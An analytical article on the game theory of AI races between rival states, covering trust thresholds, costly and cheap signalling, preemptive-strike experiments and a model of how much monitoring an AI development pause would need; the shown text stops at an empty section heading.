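# Mutual verification in AI races: why each side doubts the other's restraint

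## What each side must believe before it holds back

In an AI race, rival states and the companies within them each try to build more capable artificial intelligence before the other does. Under mutual restraint, both governments instead keep development below an agreed or announced limit, for example by pausing the training of stronger models. This creates a problem of mutual verification, because each government has to judge from what it can observe whether the other is holding back. Writers on the subject usually have the United States and China in mind, and they take most of their tools from the study of nuclear arms races.

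The rival's choice matters partly because getting ahead may bring a large advantage. Some analysts expect that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, could dominate all the others. The US president, Donald Trump, put it this way: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the technology also carries dangers that both sides share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three risks of racing: the rival may win, fear of a shift in power may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI it has built. Losing control would harm the loser of the race as much as the winner. So a government that stops alone gives up the advantage and still faces the danger from its rival's project. It also can't easily tell how far that project has got. Rendall and colleagues point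 out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and the available measures of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong.

### Two games with the same four payoffs

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, simplifies this situation to two states that each choose whether to hold back or advance. A state's payoff is C (cooperation) if both hold back, T (temptation) if it alone advances, R (race) if both advance, and S ("sucker") if it alone holds back. Each payoff sums up everything the government cares about in that outcome, including security, wealth and the chance of catastrophe.

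Officials ranked outcomes this way before game theory existed. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built (T), it would gain a good deal. If Russia alone built (S), Britain would be much worse off. If both built (R), the two lines would roughly cancel out and Britain would merely have spent the money. The memorandum therefore favoured building, but it left out C, the case in which neither side builds.

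Theorists look for a Nash equilibrium to work out where such a contest could settle. This is a combination of choices in which neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains it with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Both going to one shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the other, even though one friend would have preferred a different place. An equilibrium would last once the players had reached it, but the concept does not predict which one they will reach.

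Two games matter for an AI race, and with suitable numbers they differ in a single payoff.

| Outcome for a state | Payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | C | 4 | 4 |
| It alone advances | T | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | R | 2 | 2 |
| It alone holds back | S | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. The only equilibrium is a joint race, which gives each side 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get from joint restraint. In the trust dilemma, a state does best by matching its rival, so joint restraint and a joint race are both equilibria. This game is also called the assurance game, or the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one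 of them can leave and catch a rabbit alone.

People who call an AI race inevitable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, but their evidence often fits both games. Roussel and colleagues cite a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. If that is right, R is above S, which is true in both columns of the table. A prisoner's dilemma also requires T to be above C, meaning that a government would rather win the race than have nobody run it.

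Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, deny this second step. They argue that a government which expects superintelligence to bring decisive military power should also expect its rivals to consider attacking the project before it succeeds. They add that it should expect such a powerful system to threaten its makers if they lose control of it. On that reasoning, even the front-runner does better under a joint pause. Roussel and colleagues find that either game is possible, and that which one applies depends most on how much harm governments think an uncontrolled system would do.

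### The trust threshold

In a trust dilemma the better choice depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. Write p for that probability. A state that holds back gets C with probability p and S otherwise, an average of pC + (1 − p)S. A state that advances gets pT + (1 − p)R. Holding back is at least as good when

p(C − T) ≥ (1 − p)(R − S).

On the left is what restraint gains if the rival also shows restraint, times the chance that it does. On the right is what restraint costs if the rival races, times the chance of that. Solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which holding back is the better choice:

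p* = (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)].

With C = 4, T = 3, R = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. At that probability, racing and holding back have the same expected payoff, about 2.67. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back should therefore race, even though it would much prefer that neither side did.

If being left behind would be a disaster, with S at −20, the threshold becomes 22/(1 + 22), or about 96%. A government that is 90% sure the other side will hold back should now race, even though joint restraint is still the best outcome for both states and the rival is no more hostile than before. Jervis argued that the fear of being exploited drives such situations most strongly. A hunter who will starve if he misses one meal may chase the rabbit even if he likes venison and trusts his companions.

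The American debate over the hydrogen bomb involved the same disagreement about S. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Both groups could have agreed on what Moscow was likely to do and still reached opposite conclusions.

Fear of subjection to a rival raises the assurance a government needs before it holds back, but a danger that both states share lowers it. If any advance by either state in the table's prisoner's dilemma also risks a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by 3 points on average, T falls from 5 to 2, R from 2 to −1 and S from 0 to −3, while C stays at 4. The game becomes a trust dilemma with a threshold of 2/(2 + 2), or one half. If two hurried projects are much more dangerous than one, R may drop below S, and then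 a state should hold back whatever its rival does, a case Roussel and colleagues call "Safe Harmony".

Whether verification has to be nearly flawless depends on how much weight each outcome gets. Katzke and Futerman conclude that it could be "far from perfect", because joint restraint is so much better than a race. In their illustrative game, joint restraint is worth 10 and a joint race 1, while a state that advances alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The printed table reverses the last two payoffs, which must be a slip, since the game would then not be the trust dilemma they describe.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above 1/9, or about 11%. But that threshold depends on the payoff for holding back alone (S) being only one point below the payoff for a joint race (R). If S were −20, the threshold would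 be 21/29, or about 72%. The gap between joint restraint and a joint race is therefore not enough to establish their conclusion. Their conclusion also depends on a race being nearly as bad as losing one, and they offer reasons for thinking so.

No threshold exists in a prisoner's dilemma. C − T is negative, so a state that holds back loses something even if its rival is certain to do the same, and it loses more if the rival races. With the numbers in the table, the formula gives a probability of 200%, which is impossible. In a single round, better information about the rival cannot help, because the state does better by racing whatever it believes. Repeated play can change this, as Jervis noted, since each state then has a reason to want both of them deprived of the power to defect. Otherwise, the payoffs have to change before restraint makes sense.

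Each state's threshold depends on its own four payoffs, and both states must reach their thresholds for both to hold back. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, derive the same condition as a ceiling on mistrust. They set C at 1 and R at 0, write g for T and −l for S, and find that peaceful states can both hold back only if neither puts the chance of facing a determined aggressor above (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). When the payoffs in the first example above are rescaled this way, the ceiling is one third, which is one minus the two-thirds threshold.

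Their analysis also shows that one state's distrust can lead both states to race. Suppose everyone knows that state A would reciprocate restraint, but A thinks B is too likely to race. A will then race, and B, foreseeing this, will race too, even if it wanted a joint pause. When both states trust each other enough, restraint becomes possible but not certain, because both racing is still an equilibrium.

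### What a government may be unsure of

The number p combines different kinds of doubt. A government may not know what its rival is doing now, such as whether a particular data centre is training a model above the limit or whether a covert project exists elsewhere. It may also not know what the rival wants. Game theorists call a player's hidden motives its type, and the types that matter most here are a state willing to reciprocate and a state determined to race. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call imperfect observation of a rival's actions "misperception" and uncertainty about its preferences or capabilities "mistrust".

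Each side is also unsure what the rival will want later. "Minds can be changed, new leaders can come to power", Jervis wrote, and no government can bind its successors. A state may make a sincere promise today and have reason to break it in three years, which theorists call a commitment problem.

Evidence that settles one of these doubts can leave the others unresolved. Inspectors may find a data centre running within the limit, but a determined racer waiting for a better moment would look the same. Proof that the rival's leaders sincerely prefer a joint pause would not show what they are doing, since sincere leaders may be racing out of fear. Jervis judged that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a state will not turn aggressive later. He still thought inspection valuable because it relieves the immediate worry and gives warning of trouble to come, which may be enough to make cooperation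 feasible now.

Several modest doubts can also add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a side sees an 80% chance that its rival prefers joint restraint, a 90% chance that a rival with that preference is holding back today, and a 90% chance that such a rival, if holding back today, will continue for as long as the agreement has to last. The chance that all three are true is just under 65%, less than the two thirds required in the milder of the two examples above. Monitoring, which means gathering information on what a rival does, with or without its cooperation, can raise the second figure. However, a search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it would have detected a violation.

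### Origins in the nuclear arms race

The idea that enemies might restrain their arms together took shape around 1960. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that hostile states share military interests in avoiding a war that neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. They wanted each side to have "reassurance that restraint on the part of potential enemies will be matched" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control*, 2019). According to Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, talk in Washington of shared interests with Moscow could sound dangerously close to being soft on Communism. But Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, wrote that the common interest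 "does not depend on trust and good faith". He pointed to the pause in nuclear testing then in force, which no treaty or inspections backed. He thought both sides were probably keeping to it, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise, because each expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. The pause ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

Jervis explained how fear arises between states that mean no harm. He defined the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid a neighbour's coast or cut off that neighbour's colonies. A government that does not see how its own forces threaten others will read their alarm as proof of bad intentions and arm further.

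Five views address what blocks mutual restraint in AI or how states could overcome it. One is that states race out of fear, even if both would keep to a joint pause, because neither can rule out that the other is determined to win. A second is that the cause is temptation. A breakout is an advance that gains a decisive position before the rival can respond, and the advantage may be so large that no promise to forgo it is believable. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the obstacle is inspection, because access open enough to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses that the other side can exploit. More hopeful writers hold that a state can prove its restraint through costly signals, which are acts that a state bent on racing would lose too much by copying. On the fifth view, states can hold back without trusting each other if each threatens to sabotage any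 project that looks like a breakout.

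## The view that fear of the other side causes the race

On this view, two governments that would both keep to a joint pause may still race if each expects the other to race, even if neither is greedy or reckless. This account is right only if governments prefer a joint pause to winning the race, and something stops rational governments with that preference from achieving a pause.

### Why winning may not be worth much

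Katzke and Futerman argue for a joint pause from the premises of people who want to race. These include that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or attack before it was complete, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman grant all this, then examine the threats the winner would still have to survive.

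War is the most immediate danger. A nuclear-armed rival that expected its deterrent to fail might strike the leader's data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, betting that the war would stay limited. It might not attack if it failed to grasp what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either. Secrecy might protect the leader's project, though Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide something so large. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. A rival that can steal the leader's research keeps pace, and blocking the theft gives it more reason to attack.

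A state that avoided war would still have to control the system. The sudden jump that makes superintelligence decisive also leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a race tempts governments to move resources from control to capabilities. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman warn that an American project meant to defend liberal democracy could end it. This risk is a weaker reason for restraint than war or loss of control, because the people who decide whether to race may expect to hold that power.

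One of their examples shows how fear can still push such a government into building. The United States is close to superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it builds. If it thought the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%, it would hold back, even though its aims and the technology would be the same.

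Katzke and Futerman suggest that each side might only need to show that it is rational, since each would then see that the other had no reason to race. But a rational government could reject their premises. If it was confident that it could control the system and hide it until it was too late for its rival to respond, it would still prefer to win. Whether either government thinks this way is an empirical question, but suspecting that it does is enough to give its rival a reason to race.

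### How a small doubt spreads

Jervis thought that arms spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that fully rational leaders can fall into one too. Its model formalises Schelling's story of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

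In the model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets 0. Building costs a government c, and building alone also brings a gain of μ. A government that stays unarmed while its rival builds loses d. In the notation used earlier, C is 0, T is μ − c, R is −c and S is −d. The cost c covers moral and political costs as well as money. Each government knows its own cost, but knows only how likely each possible cost is for its rival. Baliga and Sjöström assume that d is larger than any possible c, so every government would arm if it were certain that its rival would.

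A government with a cost below μ arms whatever it expects, and any other government is in a trust dilemma. If q is the probability that the rival arms (one minus the p used earlier), a government arms when

c ≤ (1 − q)μ + qd.

Suppose that only a few possible governments have costs below μ. A government with a cost just above μ would not arm against a peaceful rival, but even a small chance that its rival is one of those few is enough to make it arm. A government with a slightly higher cost now has to fear both kinds, so it arms as well, and this alarms governments with still higher costs.

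Whether the spread continues depends on how many more governments arm as q rises. Suppose the share of possible governments that arm is 0.05 + q, up to a maximum of 1. Then 5% always arm, and the trust thresholds of the rest lie evenly between 5% and 100%. If nobody expected arming, 5% would arm. Once governments expect that, 10% arm, and once they expect 10%, 15% do. If the share is instead 0.05 + 0.5q, each rise in q produces only half as large a rise in arming.

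| Step in the reasoning | Share arming under 0.05 + q | Share arming under 0.05 + 0.5q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 15% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 25% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 50% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 10.0% |

These are steps in the leaders' reasoning, not years of building, so a race can begin before either side has observed anything. The chance of arming settles where q = 0.05 + 0.5q, which is 10%. If the multiplier were 0.9, it would settle at 50%. With a multiplier of 1, arming would become certain even if only one government in a thousand always armed, though the reasoning would take a thousand steps. So the number of governments that always arm can matter much less than how nervous the others are.

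Baliga and Sjöström's general rule is a "multiplier condition", which requires that F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of possible governments whose cost is c or less. If the condition holds, the only equilibrium is for every government to arm, however small μ is. Evenly spread costs always satisfy it, as in the rule 0.05 + q. With such costs, the multiplier also grows with d, so fear should spread more easily if losing a race to superintelligence would be as disastrous as advocates of racing believe.

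The condition fails if nervous governments, those with low costs, are rare enough that a calm government is unlikely to meet one. Restraint then becomes possible, but so does a joint race, because every government in the model would arm if it were certain the other would race. The rule 0.05 + 0.5q can therefore hold in the model only while alarm is low. The condition also fails if each side knows the other's payoffs fairly precisely. A tiny doubt can therefore cause a race only if each government is also unsure, over a wide range, how nervous the other is.

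A small doubt can spread only if each side is unsure of the other's motives. Suppose everyone knows that state A will arm only if it sees more than a 20% chance of facing an armed rival, while there is a 5% chance that state B will arm no matter what. A can then safely hold back, and unless B is set on arming, it can too, because it knows A's motives. One government could therefore stop the spread by making its own motives clear, as long as its doubts about the other were modest.

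### What costless messages can do

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. Such messages seem useless here, because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström confirm that the race would still be certain under the obvious scheme, in which tougher governments announce that they are hawks and gentler ones announce that they are doves.

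They find a less obvious scheme that works. "Very tough" governments have the lowest costs of arming and include all those that always arm. "Normal" governments have the highest costs, and "fairly tough" governments lie in between and care most about matching their rival. Normal and very tough governments both announce "Dove", while fairly tough ones announce "Hawk". If both sides announce Hawk, neither arms. If one announces Hawk and the other Dove, both arm. If both announce Dove, normal governments don't arm and very tough ones do.

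No government gains by changing its message. A very tough government wants to exploit an unarmed rival, and it is most likely to find one if it announces Dove. A normal government would end up in more races if it announced Hawk. A fairly tough government does not want to risk trusting a rival that falsely announces Dove, and announcing Hawk ensures that it will match its rival's choice. Its honesty also helps the doves, because a normal government that hears "Dove" knows that its rival is not fairly tough. Without those intermediate types, alarm cannot spread to the calmest governments.

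With this scheme, the chance of a race falls from certainty to nearly zero as governments that always arm become very rare. With evenly spread costs, the scheme can bring joint restraint to 90% only if fewer than one possible government in a thousand always arms. For the rule 0.05 + q, the equations put the chance of joint restraint at only about 35% in one equilibrium and 45% in another. Both sides must also take the messages seriously, since there is always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores them. It must also be very likely that the true game is a trust dilemma, because talk does not help when both sides are known to prefer arming whatever the other does. Talk also cannot repair a faulty warning system.

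Even when talk works, very tough governments sometimes exploit normal ones. Baliga and Sjöström point to Hitler, who signed a naval agreement in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British and did not intend to respect it. Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the types but hardly test the theory, because historians classify leaders after seeing what they did. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested the model in a laboratory. Communication made participants less likely to choose the arming strategy, even where a race was the only equilibrium without communication.

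### Attacks out of fear in the laboratory

It is hard to tell from history whether a government armed out of fear or ambition, but an experimenter can remove the reason for fear and see whether people still attack. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) invented a game for this purpose in *Preemptive strike*, and *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a later replication, describes the design. Two strangers each received 1,500 yen, and either could press a button within 60 seconds. If neither pressed it, both kept everything. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, took 1,000 yen away from the other player and prevented that player from striking back.

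In an experiment by Simunovic and colleagues, attacking could never earn a player more than mutual restraint, yet almost half the participants attacked. In another version, only one player could attack, so that player had nothing to fear, and just one participant in 26 attacked. Spiteful players could have done equal harm in both versions, so the researchers concluded that most attackers had acted out of fear.

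The payoffs suggest that this fear was reasonable. If both players attack and each is equally likely to be first, each can expect 950 yen. With C = 1,500, T = 1,400, R = 950 and S = 500, the trust threshold is 450/550, or about 82%, so anyone who saw more than an 18% chance of being attacked did better, on average, to attack. Since nearly half the players attacked, attacking had the higher expected payoff, although everyone would have done better if nobody had attacked.

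The replication gave 176 students 1,000 yen each and reduced the victim's loss to 500 yen, which lowers the threshold to about 67%. In this version, 19.3% attacked. Both studies sorted players into arbitrary groups, and the attack rate barely depended on whether the opponent was in the player's own group. The fairest comparison is therefore with the group version of the original study, in which about 30% attacked. The theory would predict this drop, but the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

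Fear does not explain every attack. *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* (Liu, Song and Li, 2022) ran a similar game with 140 Chinese students. When both players had a button, 57% attacked, but so did 32% of those whose opponent had none. The instructions described the button as a way to prevent losses, which may have led some players to press it for no good reason. In another round, players could also choose a blue button that blocked any attack at a small, equal cost to both. Among those who faced a threat, 46% chose the blue button and 13% attacked.

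An opponent's nationality can change how likely people think an attack is. Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017), in *War or Peace?*, had 320 American, Chinese and Japanese students play a game against opponents from each country. Chinese students expected 46% of Americans to attack them, but only 34% of other Chinese. They also attacked Americans more often than they attacked other Chinese, by 12 percentage points. American students made no such distinction, though they expected about half of every group to attack. In all three countries, people who expected more attacks were more likely to attack. Most attackers switched to a defensive button when they could.

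States decide through committees, but a short discussion may not make preemptive attacks less likely. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, gave groups of three people five minutes to talk before playing. Groups attacked other groups about as often as individuals attacked other individuals, around 40% of the time.

Together these experiments show that people who would all gain from restraint may attack because others could attack them. They cannot show how often governments do so. Governments have months to deliberate, they can watch and talk to each other, and they can usually respond to a first move. In the game, the player who attacked a fraction of a second sooner won, and the loser could not respond. An AI race resembles the game only if a breakout would be very fast and final. The experimenters also set the payoffs so that mutual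 restraint was best for everyone, and whether that is true of an AI race is disputed.

### Would monitoring end such a race?

If fear is the only cause, each side should stop racing once it can see that the other has stopped. Katzke and Futerman themselves think that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide. Critics can therefore argue that if two governments keep racing even though they can watch each other, at least one probably wants to win. A laboratory experiment reported in *What Makes People Go to War?* (2016) seems to support them, since removing the threat from the other group led to full peace.

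However, both this experiment and the one-button game removed the threat, which monitoring does not do. A rival seen holding back today could still resume work next month, so observing its restraint helps only if a later change would be visible in time to respond. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the two sides choose simultaneously, so neither can wait for such evidence. Monitoring could stop this kind of race only if it turned that single choice into a series of smaller ones, each of which the other side could see and respond to.

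Each government must also believe that its rival feels reassured. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, study two countries that are unsure whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Each receives its own slightly inaccurate reading of how much an attacker would gain. A country defects if its reading clearly indicates a prisoner's dilemma. A country with a slightly more reassuring reading also defects, because it knows its rival's may be less reassuring, and the same reasoning applies to each more reassuring reading in turn. Neither country cooperates, even if each is certain that the other would return cooperation and that the other knows this, because doubt remains further along the chain of what each knows about the other's knowledge. Acharya and Ramsay also find that cheap talk often fails to help.

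Leaders do not reason through endless layers of belief, which Acharya and Ramsay offer as a metaphor for deep suspicion. Their result also requires restraint to be fairly risky, with a trust threshold above one half in their main examples. But *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on AI strategy, notes that in practice governments cannot be sure what an adversary knows about their capabilities. Intelligence services keep their findings secret, so a government may be satisfied that its rival has stopped without the rival knowing this. The rival may then race out of fear.

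Better spying alone may therefore do little to calm a race driven by fear. Baliga and Sjöström note that in some related models, precise public information can make cooperation possible again because each side knows that the other has it. Inspection reports sent to both governments at once would be closer to public information than secret satellite pictures are. Katzke and Futerman add that a lack of political will is a bigger barrier than technology, so a race may continue because nobody has yet agreed to such inspections. If both governments had timely, shared evidence of each other's restraint and one of them raced anyway, fear of what the other was doing would no longer explain the race well.

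## The view that the temptation to cheat causes the race

On this view, a government would break a pause even if it was sure that its rival was complying. The two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance alone can't help. An agreement lasts only if neither side expects to gain by cheating, so each needs a good enough chance of detecting the other's cheating in time to respond.

### How a shift in power can break a deal

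War destroys much of what states fight over, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that they keep secrets about their strength and resolve and have an incentive to mislead each other. Another is the commitment problem. To isolate it, Fearon assumes that the states understand each other's motives perfectly and that these motives never change.

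His example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated play, which can support cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, does not help here because the first betrayal kills its victim. A breakout that gave one state permanent dominance would also leave its rival unable to retaliate.

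States are in the gunslingers' position when striking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time, and that each side loses the equivalent of 15% of the disputed prize by fighting. Attacking first is then worth 55% of the prize to either state, so each needs at least that much to stay peaceful, and no division can give both of them 55%. An even split would be better for both than a war on equal terms, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

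Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet until then they had lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages more often make other disputes worse, by leaving fewer agreements that both sides would keep. This counts against the idea that temptation alone would start an AI race. But AI would probably keep changing while an agreement was in force, so a temptation too weak to start a race at first could grow.

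A state that expects to become stronger has a similar problem. It may offer generous terms today, but its rival knows that it will have reason to demand more once it is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, is at work in this case and the first-strike case. Suppose that two states are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each can expect 40% of the original prize from fighting now. If one of them will soon have an 80% chance of winning, it will then insist on at least 64%, leaving its rival 36%. A patient rival therefore fights now. If the chance were to rise only to 70%, the rival would be left with 44% and would keep the peace.

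In general, a patient state prefers to fight when

Δ(1 − f) > f,

where Δ is the coming rise in its rival's chance of winning and f is the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. When f is one fifth, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Neither side has to misjudge the other.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of preemptive war before one state develops it. Powell's account of first strikes also fits a pause closely. In his account, a state that bargains when it could attack gives its opponent a chance to strike first, which amounts to a shift in power. Similarly, a state that keeps a pause this month leaves its rival free to break out next month. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up or limiting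 the sources of its new strength. An AI pause would be such a limit, but it would itself need enforcing.

Fearon also rejects the idea that fear alone keeps two states from cooperating. He argues that if each would hold back whenever the other did, they should be able to agree to do so by talking, and he finds it "farfetched" that states would fail at this when there are only two of them. His objection holds when both sides know that they are in a trust dilemma. It is weaker against the later models of Baliga and Sjöström and of Acharya and Ramsay, in which each side doubts the other's motives or beliefs.

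Powell adds that learning more about an opponent can make conflict more likely. By the summer of 1939, British leaders had grown more confident that they faced an adversary they would rather fight than satisfy. If the temptation to cheat causes an AI race, openness about motives could likewise confirm that each side would cheat if it could.

### The price of deterring a breakout

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much monitoring an AI pause would need to make cheating unprofitable, and whether both governments would pay for it. His model has a leader and a follower, with the same payoffs in the main example. Survival is worth 1 to each, and complete control of the future is worth another 4. Each gets half the control if both pause or both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a side's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

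| Outcome for a state | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if it does | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (C) | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It alone advances (T) | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It alone holds back (S) | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, each pays ηm up front, where η (eta) is the price of a unit of monitoring, and then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. When only one state advances, inspectors make findings at an average rate of m a month, and every finding is true and public. If a finding comes within the other state's response window of w months, that state can restart its own programme, which turns the breakout into an ordinary race. Otherwise, the breakout succeeds.

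The threat to restart is believable because a race pays 1.0 and continuing to wait pays only 0.6. The cheat therefore gets R if inspectors catch it in time and T if they don't. The chance that w months pass without a finding is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay when

e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R ≤ C.

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

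The term ξ (xi) measures the temptation to cheat. With Gan's payoffs it is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. A shorter window requires more monitoring, because inspectors have less time to find anything.

Each government also has to prefer the agreement to an open race after paying for the monitoring. That requires C − ηm ≥ R, which sets an upper limit:

m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, so neither state will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At the start of the pause, when both windows are 12 months, only about 0.032 findings a month are needed for deterrence, so an agreement is possible.

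At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to make a finding and would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. This is enough because a cheat that is caught ends up 1.5 worse off than if it had kept the agreement, while one that succeeds ends up only 0.7 better off. Weighted by their probabilities, the loss and the gain are equal.

Monitoring in this example removes the motive for a breakout, but a government that tried one anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. It might try because it valued winning more than the inspectors had assumed, or because it underestimated the risk of being caught. Even the most monitoring that both sides would accept leaves a 51% chance of success. To bring that down to 10%, they would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times their limit.

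The result is sensitive to the size of the temptation. If the payoff from a successful breakout were 4.0 instead of 3.2 and the other payoffs stayed the same, deterrence at the start would need 0.058 findings a month. That is just above the limit, so the governments could not reach an agreement.

Fear can still break the agreement, because monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, the trust threshold is 100%, so a government would race if it had the slightest doubt about its rival. At 0.045 findings a month, the threshold falls to about 52%. The extra monitoring gives governments a margin against both temptation and fear, but it uses up more than half of each government's remaining gain from the agreement.

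### Why the time to respond runs out

A pause needs more monitoring the longer it lasts. Gan assumes that compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to develop and run AI, keeps doubling every six months while capabilities do not advance. The leader's visible advantage stays the same, but a breakout that starts later has more compute behind it.

At the start, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. It gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer are left to copy as the gap closes. After that it depends on its own research, which speeds up with more compute. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of the pause and to 5.7 months after two years. Gan treats the catch-up time as the time the leader has to detect and respond to a breakout, minus any delay in restarting.

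The two limits on monitoring meet at a critical window of

w = ξη/(C − R) = 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time reaches that length 18.9 months into the pause, which is the last review date at which both governments would accept the monitoring needed for the next stage of the agreement. At month 24 inspectors could still deter a breakout, but after paying for them each government would get 0.70 from the agreement and 1.0 from an open race, so both would refuse. The agreement can therefore end openly, without anyone cheating. Powell describes a similar calculation in arms policy, where a state may fight to remove a threat because deterring it forever would cost more.

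The date moves a long way when a single input changes:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |

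With cheaper monitoring, month 31.8 is only the point where the model stops applying, because a breakout that late could not succeed before the planned 36-month pause ends. Safety research also helps by making joint restraint less dangerous and so more valuable, which weakens the temptation to cheat and raises the amount governments will pay for inspection.

States that are more evenly matched have less time. A follower that is still six months behind, but has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the two states would pay for. Halving the price of monitoring would make an agreement possible at the start, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

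If the two states have equal capabilities, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. Monitoring can deter cheating only if a breakout needs a substantial lead to be decisive. Gan measures this lead as the progress a full-speed programme would make in a given number of months from the start of the pause. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months' worth of progress, but it cannot begin if six months' worth is enough.

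An unequal balance can also cause trouble. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in an open race, the follower would gain less from joint restraint and be more tempted to break out. The last possible date would be month 10.8. In the model, the arrangement is most stable when the follower is far behind but gets a good share of the benefits.

### How much depends on chosen numbers

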